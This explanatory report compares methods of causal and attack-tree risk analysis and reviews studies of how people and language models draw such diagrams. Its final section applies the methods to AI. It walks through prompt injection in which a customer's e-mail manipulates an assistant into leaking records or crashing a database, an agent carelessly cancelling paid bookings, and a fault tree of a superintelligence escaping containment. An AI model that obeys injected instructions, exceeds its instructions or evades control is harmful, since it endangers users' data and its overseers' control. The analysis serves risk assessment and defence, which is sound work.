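total change = push + g × total change

total change = push × 1/(1 − g)

| Share returned, g | Push multiplied by |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (balancing loop) | 0.67 |
| 0 (no loop) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

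At g = 1, every trip round the loop adds another full push. Above 1, each trip adds more than the last, and the formula no longer applies. At g = 1.2, for example, it gives a meaningless −5. In a real factory, something would eventually stop the growth, such as customers cancelling orders.

Loops that pass through the same factor also affect each other. RealClimate, a website on climate science, gives the example of a loop with g = 1/3, which multiplies a change by 1.5. Two such loops multiply it by 3, because the shares add up to 2/3 before they go into the formula. Two of the factory's reinforcing loops pass through production pressure, one by way of maintenance and the other by way of running hours and breakdowns. If each returned a third of a change, the multiplier would be 3. If the balancing loop, in which longer hours reduce the backlog, returned −1/3, the multiplier would fall back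 to 1.5. (This leaves out the loop through concern about reliability.)

RealClimate calls this response non-linear, and it is non-linear in g, since the multiplier rises faster and faster as g approaches 1. But for any given g, the map's result is still proportional to the initial push. At g = 0.9, a push of 1 leads to a change of 10 and a push of 2 to a change of 20.

The formula is useful mainly for comparing loops. *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009) describes feedback analysis as a formal framework for evaluating the relative importance of different interactions in a system. The formula predicts poorly when a loop is strong and its weights are guesses. If an analyst knows only that g is between 0.8 and 0.95, the multiplier could be anywhere from 5 to 20.

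### Fuzzy cognitive maps

In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko introduced the fuzzy cognitive map, a causal map with weights and a rule for calculating how changes spread. "Fuzzy" means that factors and influences are a matter of degree. According to *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019), he based the first one on a 1982 newspaper article by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East. The map's factors included Islamic fundamentalism and the strength of the Lebanese government, which have no standard units.

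Each factor has a value that usually lies between 0 and 1, and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. In an example from *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022), a value of 0 for stress means no stress at all, 1 means as much as is physically possible, and the arrow from stress to depression has a weight of 0.5. At each step, the analyst updates all the factors at once:

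new value = f(sum of weight × current value over all incoming arrows)

The squashing function f keeps the result within range. A common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−cx))

The number c sets how steep the curve is. With a very large c, a factor is practically either off or on.

Take three factors from the factory, with a weight of −0.8 from production pressure to maintenance, −0.6 from maintenance to breakdowns and +0.7 from breakdowns to production pressure. (This last arrow is shorthand for the path through the backlog.) Let c be 1, and start with a rush of orders, so that pressure is 1, maintenance 0.5 and breakdowns 0:

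| Step | Production pressure | Maintenance | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

In the first step, maintenance receives −0.8 × 1 = −0.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.31. Breakdowns receive −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, which becomes 0.43. From step 3 on, the values stay the same to two decimal places.

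These values would be the same after any start, including one with no pressure. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2024), in *A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation*, consider such a map useless for what-if questions, because analysts usually describe a scenario through the starting values. The problem is less serious if the analyst holds a factor at a fixed value throughout the run, which Osoba and Kosko call clamping. Clamping maintenance at 1 represents owners who reserve the mechanics' hours, and clamping it at 0 represents a factory that stops maintenance.

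The next table shows the final value of breakdowns in each scenario, calculated in four ways. *FCMpy* (2021), which describes software for these maps, lists two rules besides Kosko's. The modified rule adds a factor's current value to its input, and the rescaled rule does the same but treats 0.5 as neutral.

| Calculation | Maintenance reserved | Maintenance free to vary | No maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
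| Kosko's rule, c = 1 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Kosko's rule, c = 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Modified rule, c = 1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Rescaled rule, c = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

All four calculations put the scenarios in the same order, with the fewest breakdowns when the owners reserve maintenance hours. But the values for that scenario range from 0.14 to 0.47, and nothing about the factory determines which is right. So the output can rank scenarios but doesn't give probabilities. A value of 0.44 doesn't mean a 44 per cent chance of a breakdown or 44 breakdowns a year. The 0.50 in the first two rows is what the sigmoid returns when a factor has no input.

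The ranking isn't always this stable. Nápoles and colleagues ran a map of predators, prey and grass for 20 steps, with every factor starting at 0.5. The values settled when the map used the sigmoid, but kept rising and falling in cycles when it used the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve, which runs from −1 to 1. The cycles are arguably closer to how predators and prey behave. Nápoles and colleagues conclude that the same map with a different squashing function is a different model.

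Osoba and Kosko accept that these maps predict patterns, not quantities. In their example of dolphins and a shark, every factor is either on or off. When a shark appears, the dolphins cluster and flee, then tire, then rest. Their resting attracts a shark again, so the map returns to its starting state after four steps. If the analyst keeps the shark factor on, the map settles into a three-state cycle instead. Such a pattern can reveal a consequence nobody saw in the individual arrows, but it doesn't show how many hours the dolphins have before the shark returns.

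Osoba and Kosko also made a fuzzy cognitive map from the political scientist Graham Allison's account of rivalry between the United States and China. It predicted warlike conflict for nearly 80 per cent of the input scenarios, which they treated as equally likely. That figure would equal the probability of war only if the scenarios really were equally likely and the map were right about each one.

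The squashing function makes effects disproportionate, so these maps are non-linear in both senses. But the analyst chooses the shape of the curve rather than deriving it from evidence about the factory, and usually applies the same curve to every factor. The curve is also nearly flat at both ends. With c = 1, inputs of 5 and 10 give 0.993 and 0.99995, so a bad situation and one twice as bad get almost the same value.

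Barbrook-Johnson and Penn explain in their textbook *Systems Mapping* (2022) that some analysts use an arrow's weight for how certain they are that one factor affects another, while others use it for the size of the effect. It is often unclear which they mean, so a weight of 0.9 could stand for a tiny effect that everyone is sure of. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn used fuzzy cognitive maps themselves, but found that the researcher's assumptions often influenced the results more than the participants' knowledge did. They moved to a method that analyses the network of arrows without simulating it.

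Experts also agree more readily on signs than on magnitudes, and the same expert may give a different magnitude on another day. Osoba and Kosko therefore suggest asking each expert only for −1, 0 or +1 and averaging the answers. If the experts are roughly a random sample, the average approaches that of all experts as more are asked. It may still be wrong, because all of them may overlook the same arrow. And if one expert answers +1 and another −1, the average is 0, the same as if both thought there was no connection.

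### Stocks, delays and thresholds

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed around 1960, replaces the general-purpose squashing function with equations for the particular system. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) note in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* that stopping at a qualitative map without building a simulation has been a problem in the field for decades.

The basic element is the stock, an amount that builds up or drains away, like water in a bath. Flows fill or empty it. In the factory, the repair jobs waiting for a mechanic are a stock, new faults flow in and finished repairs flow out:

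jobs next week = jobs this week + new faults − repairs

Suppose 40 faults occur in a normal week, plus one for every ten jobs already waiting, because neglected machines damage other parts. The mechanics can do up to 50 repairs a week. With 100 jobs waiting, there are 40 + 10 = 50 new faults, and the mechanics just keep up. With fewer they gain ground, and with more they lose it:

| Week | Jobs waiting, if 90 at the start | Jobs waiting, if 110 at the start |
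|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 110 |
| 10 | 74 | 126 |
| 20 | 33 | 167 |
| 25 | 0 | 208 |

A difference of 20 postponed repairs determines whether the mechanics clear the jobs in half a year or keep falling further behind. The effect is out of proportion to its cause, and the threshold of 100 follows from the number of faults and the mechanics' capacity. A signed map of the same loop would show only that waiting jobs cause faults and faults add to the waiting jobs.

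Delays can also change the outcome. One more mechanic could do another five repairs a week, which would raise the threshold to 150 jobs. If the factory starts with 110 jobs waiting and the new mechanic is ready after 10 weeks, 126 jobs are waiting by then and the number begins to fall. If hiring and training take 20 weeks, 167 jobs are waiting, and the number keeps growing even with the extra mechanic.

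To build such a model, the analyst has to estimate the initial stocks, an equation for every flow, the length of each delay and any limits on capacity. All of these have units, so the analyst can compare them with records. The results can still be very sensitive to small errors. If ten waiting jobs cause 0.8 extra faults a week instead of one, the threshold rises to 125 jobs, and the factory that started with 110 recovers without help.

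A single run gives one future and no probability. Osoba and Kosko observe that modellers often deal with uncertainty only at the end, by varying the inputs to see how much the results change. The analyst can get a probability by estimating how likely each input value is and running the model many times. If 0.8 and 1 were equally likely in the example, the jobs would have a 50 per cent chance of piling up without limit. The simulation derives that probability from the analyst's judgement about the input.

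### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network uses probabilities from the start. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Suppose production pressure is high in 40 per cent of months. The factory postpones maintenance in 70 per cent of the months with high pressure and in 20 per cent of the others. The chance of a major breakdown is 30 per cent in a month when the factory postpones maintenance and 10 per cent otherwise. Then:

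chance of postponed maintenance = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

chance of a major breakdown = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18

The analyst can also reason backwards from an effect to its causes. If a major breakdown has occurred, the chance that the factory had postponed maintenance rises from 0.40 to 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Osoba and Kosko acknowledge that users of a fuzzy cognitive map can't easily do this and may have to try many inputs to find those that lead to a given effect.

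The probabilities in the tables aren't weights that an analyst can multiply along a path. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.3 gives 0.21, but the chance of a breakdown in a month with high pressure is 0.24, because breakdowns also happen in months when the mechanics do their work.

The tables can represent non-linear effects. For example, a machine might have a 1 per cent chance of breaking down if it is new and regularly maintained, 5 per cent if it is either old or not regularly maintained, and 40 per cent if it is both. The analyst can enter the jump to 40 per cent directly, which would be impossible with a single weight per arrow, because the table has a separate entry for each combination.

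But the tables grow quickly. If every factor is either high or low, a node with three incoming arrows needs 8 probabilities and a node with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues list this growth among the limits of using Bayesian networks for AI, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated expert estimates when there is little historical data. Analysts can save work by assuming that each cause acts independently. A node with ten causes then needs only 11 numbers, one for each cause and one for all other causes combined. But for the old machine without maintenance, that assumption would give a breakdown chance of about 9 per cent instead of 40.

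The small tables together define a joint probability distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of values of all the factors. For 20 factors that are each high or low, stating that distribution directly would take more than a million numbers, but 160 are enough for the tables if no node has more than three incoming arrows. Osoba and Kosko therefore overstate the difficulty when they write that users must first state the joint distribution. They are right that exact calculation on a large network can still be very slow.

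The bigger restriction is that a standard Bayesian network excludes loops, because a loop can create contradictions. Suppose a factory does maintenance in exactly the months when a machine breaks down, and the machine breaks down in exactly the months without maintenance. If both statements refer to the same month, no probabilities can satisfy them. Excluding loops also makes experts' networks hard to combine, because merging them can create a loop.

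The remedy is to draw each month separately, as with Pearl's graphs in the previous section. Suppose the factory postpones maintenance in 60 per cent of the months that follow a major breakdown and in 20 per cent of the others, and postponed maintenance has the same effect as before. Then:

chance of a breakdown after a month with one = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22

chance of a breakdown after a month without one = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14

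After a breakdown in January, the chance is 22 per cent in February and about 16 per cent in March, then settles near 15 per cent. The analyst can use the same tables every month as long as the factory itself doesn't change.

### How many estimates does each method need?

For the factory's full map, with six factors and nine arrows, the analyst would have to supply the following:

| Method | What the analyst has to estimate | What the calculation gives |
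|---|---|---|
| Path and loop arithmetic | Nine weights in matching units | The final size of a small change |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Nine weights from −1 to 1; also a choice of update rule and squashing function | A ranking of scenarios, or a repeating pattern |
| System dynamics | Starting stocks, an equation for every flow, delays and limits | Amounts at each date |
| Bayesian network, drawn month by month | 18 probabilities if each factor is high or low, plus the first month's | The probability of each value in each month |

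The 18 probabilities are enough only if each factor depends solely on the factors that point to it. But a backlog also depends on its size the month before, and if every factor depends on its own previous value, the number doubles to 36. If factors can be low, medium or high, 72 are needed even without that dependence. Jackson and colleagues add that estimates may be correlated, for instance if one mistaken belief affects several of them. Five estimates form 10 pairs that could be correlated and ten estimates form 45, yet most current models of AI risk assume there are no correlations.

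A fuzzy cognitive map needs fewer numbers than the other methods that can simulate loops, but it doesn't specify how long a step lasts. Nápoles and colleagues want experts to choose a length, such as an hour, when they supply the weights. In their method, every arrow's effect then takes the same time, although in the factory a manager can add a shift within days while neglected machines may take months to wear out.

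The factory could reasonably use different methods for different parts of its map. It probably has records of faults and repairs, so an analyst can simulate the waiting jobs and check the result against past months. Probably nobody has measured managers' concern about reliability, so any number for it would be a judgement, whichever method the analyst used.

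## How well do people and language models draw these diagrams?

The calculations in the previous sections all start from a finished diagram. If the diagram omits an attack or has an arrow with the wrong sign, correct arithmetic will still produce a wrong answer. Experimenters have therefore counted the threats people find with a diagram, asked them questions about one, or compared what they drew with a reference. None of the experiments below checked whether a diagram predicted a real attack or prevented any harm, so a good result shows that people can use the notation, but not that using it makes them safer.

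### Finding threats with an attack tree

In 2009 Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are drawings of what ordinary and hostile users might do with a piece of software. According to *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025), attack trees were more effective, although the participants had similar opinions of the two techniques.

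Those participants were students, so *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. The practitioners also found more threats with attack trees. But misuse cases helped them find threats from earlier stages of a system's development, which is a reason to use both methods.

A count of threats is a crude measure. A trivial threat counts as much as a disastrous one, and splitting one threat into three raises the total. The count also doesn't show how many threats everybody missed.

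The advantage of a diagram may also depend on what it is compared with. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes two experiments in which Labunets and colleagues compared a visual and a textual method of assessing risk. In 2013, people found threats more effectively with the visual method. When the researchers repeated the study with similar procedures in 2017, people identified threats of equivalent quality with both methods. So it isn't safe to assume that people will find more threats with a diagram than with a well-organised text.

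Instructions might help people draw better attack trees. In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Sonderen asked system experts to draw an attack tree with only basic knowledge of the method, then one with a manual. The experts found more attacks with the manual, and their trees were easier to understand. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, since they had already drawn one tree.

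### Reading a tree and changing it

Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, tested how well people understand attack trees that include the defender's countermeasures. They ran the first experiment online with 25 students, professors and researchers. They ran the second in a classroom in Florence with 49 people, nearly all of them computer engineering students, and analysed results from 47. All participants received a short training first.

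The participants judged statements about abstract trees, whose nodes had labels such as A and B. They answered questions about concrete trees, such as one for burgling a house, and they changed trees on request, for example by adding a node in the right place. The average scores were:

| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 true-or-false statements about abstract trees | 78% | 81% |
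| 9 yes-or-no questions about concrete trees | 91% | 92% |
| 9 changes to a tree | 61% | 75% |

Broccia and colleagues set the pass mark at 60 per cent, following Italian academic grading. Every average score was significantly above it except the one of 61 per cent. They conclude that people understand the notation well but find it harder to apply.

The question format explains part of the gap. Someone who guesses gets half the true-or-false statements right, but is unlikely to guess where a new node belongs. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, those who scored 78 per cent knew about 57 per cent of the answers, and those who scored 91 per cent knew about 81 per cent. On that assumption, people read concrete trees well, but they understood the abstract rules no better than they could change a tree.

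Schiele and Gadyatskaya studied whether people need a technical background. They gave a 90-minute lecture to two groups of students at Leiden University and analysed the work of the 102 who agreed to take part. Of these, 53 were studying computer science and had programmed for an average of three years. The other 49 were mostly studying law, governance or policy and had programmed for an average of two and a half months.

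The two groups did about equally well on most tasks, and Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that attack-defence trees are highly effective for both. The evidence that the groups performed similarly is stronger than the evidence that the trees are highly effective. Both groups answered about 90 per cent of the questions about root nodes correctly. On leaf nodes, the computer scientists got 70 per cent right and the others 40 per cent. On questions about a tree's levels, they got 37 and 26 per cent right. The groups' results were similar partly because both found some of the questions hard.

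In another task, the students had to reconstruct a tree from a written description. Of the 89 trees they submitted, 57 (64 per cent) matched the original on seven counts, such as the number of attack nodes and the number of AND nodes. Trees can match on all seven counts and still have nodes in different places, so 64 per cent is an upper limit on the share of exact copies. The task was easier than an analyst's real job, because the description already included every attack.

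The students then drew a tree for a scenario of their own. A researcher rated 58 of the 87 trees as largely complete, but only 43 broke the goals down in a largely meaningful way. Thinking of attacks is apparently easier than arranging them under the right subgoals.

A few students put AND and OR children under the same node, which makes the logic ambiguous. Schiele and Gadyatskaya also counted any node with two parents as an error, because their notation forbids it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues allow such nodes, so the same drawing would be correct under their definition.

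In an earlier experiment, from 2018, Harjinder Lallie and colleagues compared fault trees with attack graphs, which follow an attack from one state of a computer system to the next. Participants had to recall, understand and apply what they had learned. They did better with attack graphs than with fault trees, and those without a computer science background did worse with both diagrams.

Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect that the labels caused the difference between the groups. Some of the fault trees had labels like "sshd_bof(1,2)", which means an attack from one computer on another's remote-login service, whereas they chose trees without technical terms for their own study. Their explanation is plausible, and although nobody has tested it by giving the same people the same tree with both kinds of label, using plain labels is an easy precaution.

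Whether to use a tree or a graph probably depends on the question. In *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs*, Gerritse (2026) showed 36 people the same scenarios in both forms. The tree made the attacker's goal and the countermeasures clearer, while the graph was better for listing the possible paths in a complex case.

These results may not hold for attack trees in general, because there is no standard way to draw one. Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2019), in *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax*, examined more than 180 published diagrams and found over 20 styles of attack tree and over 70 of attack graph. They also found little research that compares how well the styles work.

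### People and feedback

The maps of policymakers' statements in Axelrod's book contained very few loops. The policymakers may have rarely thought about feedback, or they may have thought about it but not mentioned it, since someone arguing for a policy usually describes only how it leads to benefits. We can't tell which from a map of a speech.

Experiments suggest that the problem affects people's decisions as well as what they say. Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, had people run a simulated supply chain for beer. Each player ordered from the next one up the chain and had to wait for deliveries. Customers' orders rose once and then stayed constant, but the players' orders swung up and down. Their costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a good ordering rule. The players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

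Afterwards, many players believed that customers' demand had fluctuated. On a causal map, they would have drawn an arrow from customers' demand to their own problems and left out the feedback loop through their orders. Sterman tested how people act within a feedback system, not how they draw one, so his experiment doesn't show whether a map would have helped.

A map that combines many people's views can be good even when the individual maps are poor. *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social–Ecological Systems* (Aminpour et al., 2020) averaged maps from people who had a stake in a fishery and compared the result with scientific experts' understanding of the fishery. The average from a varied group came close to the experts' view and did better than averages from groups of similar people.

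More maps didn't always improve the average. A larger crowd could do worse than a smaller one, unless the researchers first averaged the maps within each type of stakeholder and then averaged the results. An invented example shows why this can matter. Suppose the right weight for an arrow is 0.2. Thirty anglers put it at 0.8, five commercial fishers at −0.2 and five managers at 0:

average of all 40 people: (30 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0)/40 = 0.575

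average of the three groups: (0.8 − 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.2

In the first calculation, the anglers' shared mistake dominates because there are so many anglers. In the second, the three groups' mistakes cancel out, but they do so exactly only because of the figures chosen here.

Checking a diagram against expert opinion is also a weaker test than checking it against how the fishery behaves. Expert opinion is a reasonable substitute where scientists have studied a system for decades, but a poor one where the experts are guessing.

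Pooling seems to work for lists of threats too. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* compared how security experts and graduate students with no experience of security modelling used bow-tie diagrams, which put the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other. Taken together, the students covered most of the experts' threats and consequences and found some that the experts had missed. But the students concentrated on preventing the event, while the experts gave more weight to limiting the damage. The system they analysed was familiar and had clear boundaries, which presumably helped the students.

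### Language models and causal maps

A language model can turn a page of text into a causal map in seconds. Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 models in March 2025, using software that sends a user's request to a model and returns a map.

In 24 of the tests, the model had to convert a text into arrows with the correct signs. Each sentence had the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", with nonsense words for X and Y so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned about real causes. Some texts described a single arrow, and others described one loop or up to five overlapping loops. A model passed a test only if it recovered every arrow and sign and added nothing.

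Another 18 tests checked whether the model followed instructions. The model had to explain the American Revolutionary War or road rage with a map that met certain conditions, such as including "driver stress" or having at least eight feedback loops. Six of these tests set a minimum number of loops and six set a maximum.

| Model | Texts converted correctly (of 24) | Instructions followed (of 18) | Too few loops (of 6) |
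|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| o1 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 13 | 3 |

(The last column leaves out three maps that failed in more than one way.)

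GPT-4o found every arrow in every text, and all 14 of its failures were sign errors. It made these errors when a sentence described a positive influence as a decrease, as in "the fewer X there are, the fewer Y there are". The arrow should have a plus sign because the two factors move in the same direction, but GPT-4o gave it a minus. Schoenberg and colleagues note that students new to these diagrams often find the same case confusing.

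One wrong sign makes a reinforcing loop look like a balancing one, or the reverse. If a language model put a minus sign on the arrow from breakdowns to the backlog in the factory's map, the reinforcing loop through maintenance would look balancing. Two wrong signs in the same loop would cancel out, so a reader who checks only whether each loop is reinforcing or balancing could miss both.

The models also drew too few loops. Across all 11 models, at least 40 of the 66 maps that needed a minimum number of loops had too few, while only seven of the 66 that had to stay below a maximum exceeded it. The software's instructions to the models stressed feedback, and the developers had strengthened them after noticing that models tended to draw long chains that never led back to the start. A map from one of these models would therefore tend to lack loops, much as the policymakers' maps did. Schoenberg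 and colleagues suggest asking for more factors to make the maps less simple.

All 11 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since, so newer models may no longer make these errors. The conversion tests couldn't show much further progress, because two models already had perfect scores.

Those tests are also much easier than mapping a real problem, because the text states every cause and effect. The instruction tests use real subjects, but a model can pass them by inventing eight loops about road rage that have no basis in how drivers behave. Schoenberg and colleagues accept that passing is necessary but not sufficient, and they plan to test whether a map is useful for solving a problem.

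### Language models and attack trees

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an application's source code and draws attack trees for it. The developers work for Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company. A language model summarises the application, lists threats to it, then draws one tree for each threat and suggests countermeasures. Ordinary programs check that the output has the right format, and people can correct it at three points along the way.

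Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications, including one for booking travel and one for analysing health data. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application, or about 20 steps per tree. A panel of language models gave the threats, trees and countermeasures scores between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The system did much worse at matching each step to a catalogue of known attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK. The panel found only 29 per cent of the matches defensible. The system made them with a smaller program that picks the technique whose description is most similar to the step. When Leo and colleagues instead had the main language model do the whole job in a single request, 63 per cent of the matches were defensible. The single request also equalled or beat the full system on the quality of individual items, but it covered fewer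 threats and its trees were less uniform. Dividing the work into stages therefore seems to have helped quantity and consistency more than quality.

The ratings should be read with caution. The models on the panel gave closely matching scores, but models can agree because they miss the same flaws. Leo and colleagues cite research in which models scored leniently, favoured their own output and matched human ratings only moderately. To counter this, they added a checking step that could lower a score but never raise it. They were still collecting ratings from human experts, so the scores of 0.63 to 0.68 come only from one panel of models rating another model's work.

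A high rating wouldn't show that a tree is complete, either. To check completeness, a tester could take an application with known weaknesses and count how many appear in the trees. It would also help to have human analysts draw trees for the same application in the same time, as Opdahl and Sindre did when they compared two methods by the threats people found.

Leo and colleagues don't claim that the trees are sound, and they want experts to review them before anyone relies on them. That takes a lot of reading, since each application has 240 steps. Reviewers can judge whether the listed steps make sense, but they have to think of any missing steps unaided, which was already the hardest part of building a tree.

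## What happens when attack trees are applied to AI risk?

An AI system can be the target of an attack or the attacker's tool. Attack trees work better in the first case, where the analyst has one system to examine and can list what it reads, what it is allowed to do and what it could damage. An estimate of the harm AI might do to a whole society has to cover many attackers and victims. Researchers who have attempted such an estimate have either left out the numbers or replaced the tree with something coarser.

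### An assistant that reads strangers' e-mail

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools that let it run commands, send messages and change files. These tools make prompt injection more dangerous. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent follows them.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, describe a method for assessing a particular agent in the setting where somebody uses it. The analyst first maps how data moves through the system and lists the assets, such as passwords and databases. The system's owner then rates how bad it would be if each asset leaked, if someone altered it or if it became unavailable. The ratings are low, moderate and high. Each serious outcome becomes the root of an attack tree with three levels below it:

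- objectives, all of which the attacker has to achieve
- techniques, which are general methods of achieving an objective
- vectors, which are the places in this system where a technique could work, such as the support inbox as a point of entry

The analyst rates the likelihood of each vector by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill required, then allowing for the controls already in place. Two rules carry the ratings up the tree:

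likelihood of an objective = the highest rating among its vectors

likelihood of the outcome = the lowest rating among its objectives

Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and risk is likelihood times impact, so it ranges from 1 to 9. The rules only take the highest or lowest rating, so a vector that appears in several branches doesn't distort the result.

The case study is about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Van hamme and colleagues imagine a developer who runs an online booking platform alone. The developer instructs the agent through a chat app, lets it answer customers' e-mail and gives it access to the live database. They identify nine harmful outcomes, eight of them with a high impact, and work through three in detail:

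| Outcome | Source of the threat | Default settings | Sandbox only | Controls aimed at this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' records leak | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Booking platform goes down | Competitor | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Booking records become corrupted | Accident | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's commands can't access the network. The paper's abstract lists sandboxing among the controls that reduce risk, but sandboxing alone didn't change any of these three ratings.

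The first outcome shows why. The malicious customer aims to manipulate the agent through a support e-mail and to get the data out. The sandbox stops commands from sending the data, but the agent's e-mail and chat tools run outside it, and a single unblocked channel keeps the rating high. The rating falls to low only when the developer also restricts whom the agent may e-mail and filters its replies.

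None of this makes the agent harder to manipulate, since reading strangers' e-mail is part of its job. Van hamme and colleagues argue that defences can make prompt injection less likely to succeed but can't rule it out, so developers should concentrate on limiting what a manipulated agent can do. The tree supports this advice, because the outcome requires both objectives and the developer can block whichever is easier.

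The platform goes down if someone tricks the agent into sending the database a query so demanding that nothing else can run. The remedy is to limit queries in the database itself. A sandbox can't help, because the agent needs the database to do its work.

The third outcome has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent ignores the word "unpaid". It cancels paid bookings too, and the payment system starts issuing refunds. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the rating from 6 to 3, but the agent then can't cancel any bookings, and the rating doesn't reflect that loss. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change, which would keep the agent more useful.

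The risk score of 6 may be too high because the method gives each outcome the worst impact that any source of threat could cause, here the high impact of deliberate corruption. The owner rated the impact of accidental corruption as moderate, and using that rating would lower the score to 4.

The two rules also have opposite biases: the rule for objectives underestimates probability, and the rule for outcomes overestimates it. Suppose "moderate" means a probability of 0.5, and all vectors and objectives are independent. If an objective has three moderate vectors, the chance that at least one works is 0.875, but the objective is still rated moderate. If an outcome needs two moderate objectives, the chance of both is 0.25, but the outcome is also rated moderate. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and recommend also looking at all the vectors that remain open. By that measure,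 the sandbox does help, because it closes one vector.

Experts assigned the ratings by judgement and didn't test them by attacking the system. A fall from 9 to 3 means that the outcome is now a lower priority, not that the risk is a third of what it was. Knowing the order of priorities may be enough for a developer deciding which permissions to remove first.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

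Ten years earlier, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had used a fault tree for a much larger question. They wanted to show how an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, could cause a global catastrophe. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

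1. It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts by people to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Since the conditions are joined by an AND node, preventing any one of them would prevent the outcome. Barrett and Baum break some of the conditions down further and add arrows from possible interventions, such as boards that review risky research. They assign no probabilities, because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

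The tree would need many estimates. In one version of the branch on safe goals, three approaches to safety can each fail in five ways, either before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 leaves. Encouraging safety research could affect each leaf differently, so an analyst would need 30 estimates to assess this one intervention.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure of the logic at some nodes, which they labelled "AND/OR?". For example, safety measures built in before launch and measures taken during self-improvement might each be sufficient, or the AI might be safe only if both work. Suppose each has a 0.3 chance of failing, independently of the other. If either measure is sufficient, the chance of disaster is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If both are necessary, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The logic of this one node therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than five, even with the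 leaf values fixed. An analyst who thinks the two possibilities equally likely would use the average, 0.30.

Experts also disagree about the conditions themselves. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the model to represent a dispute between two experts, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. They disagreed in part about the fifth condition, whether an AI might develop, without human help, values that humans would approve of. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy found that accounting for differences between experts can greatly change the estimated risk.

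A more basic objection is that such a tree reduces interacting causes to events that either happen or don't. In the tree, somebody either creates a seed AI or doesn't, but Barrett and Baum explain in their text that the date also matters. An AI created early would probably improve itself more slowly, which would make it easier to contain, but researchers would have had less time to learn how to make it safe. The date therefore affects the third and fourth conditions in opposite directions.

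To illustrate this effect with invented figures, suppose early and late creation are equally likely. If creation is early, containment fails with probability 0.2 and safety work fails with probability 0.8. If it is late, these probabilities are reversed. Each has an average failure probability of 0.5, so an analyst who treats the failures as independent calculates a 0.25 probability that both fail. The correct probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, whether creation is early or late.

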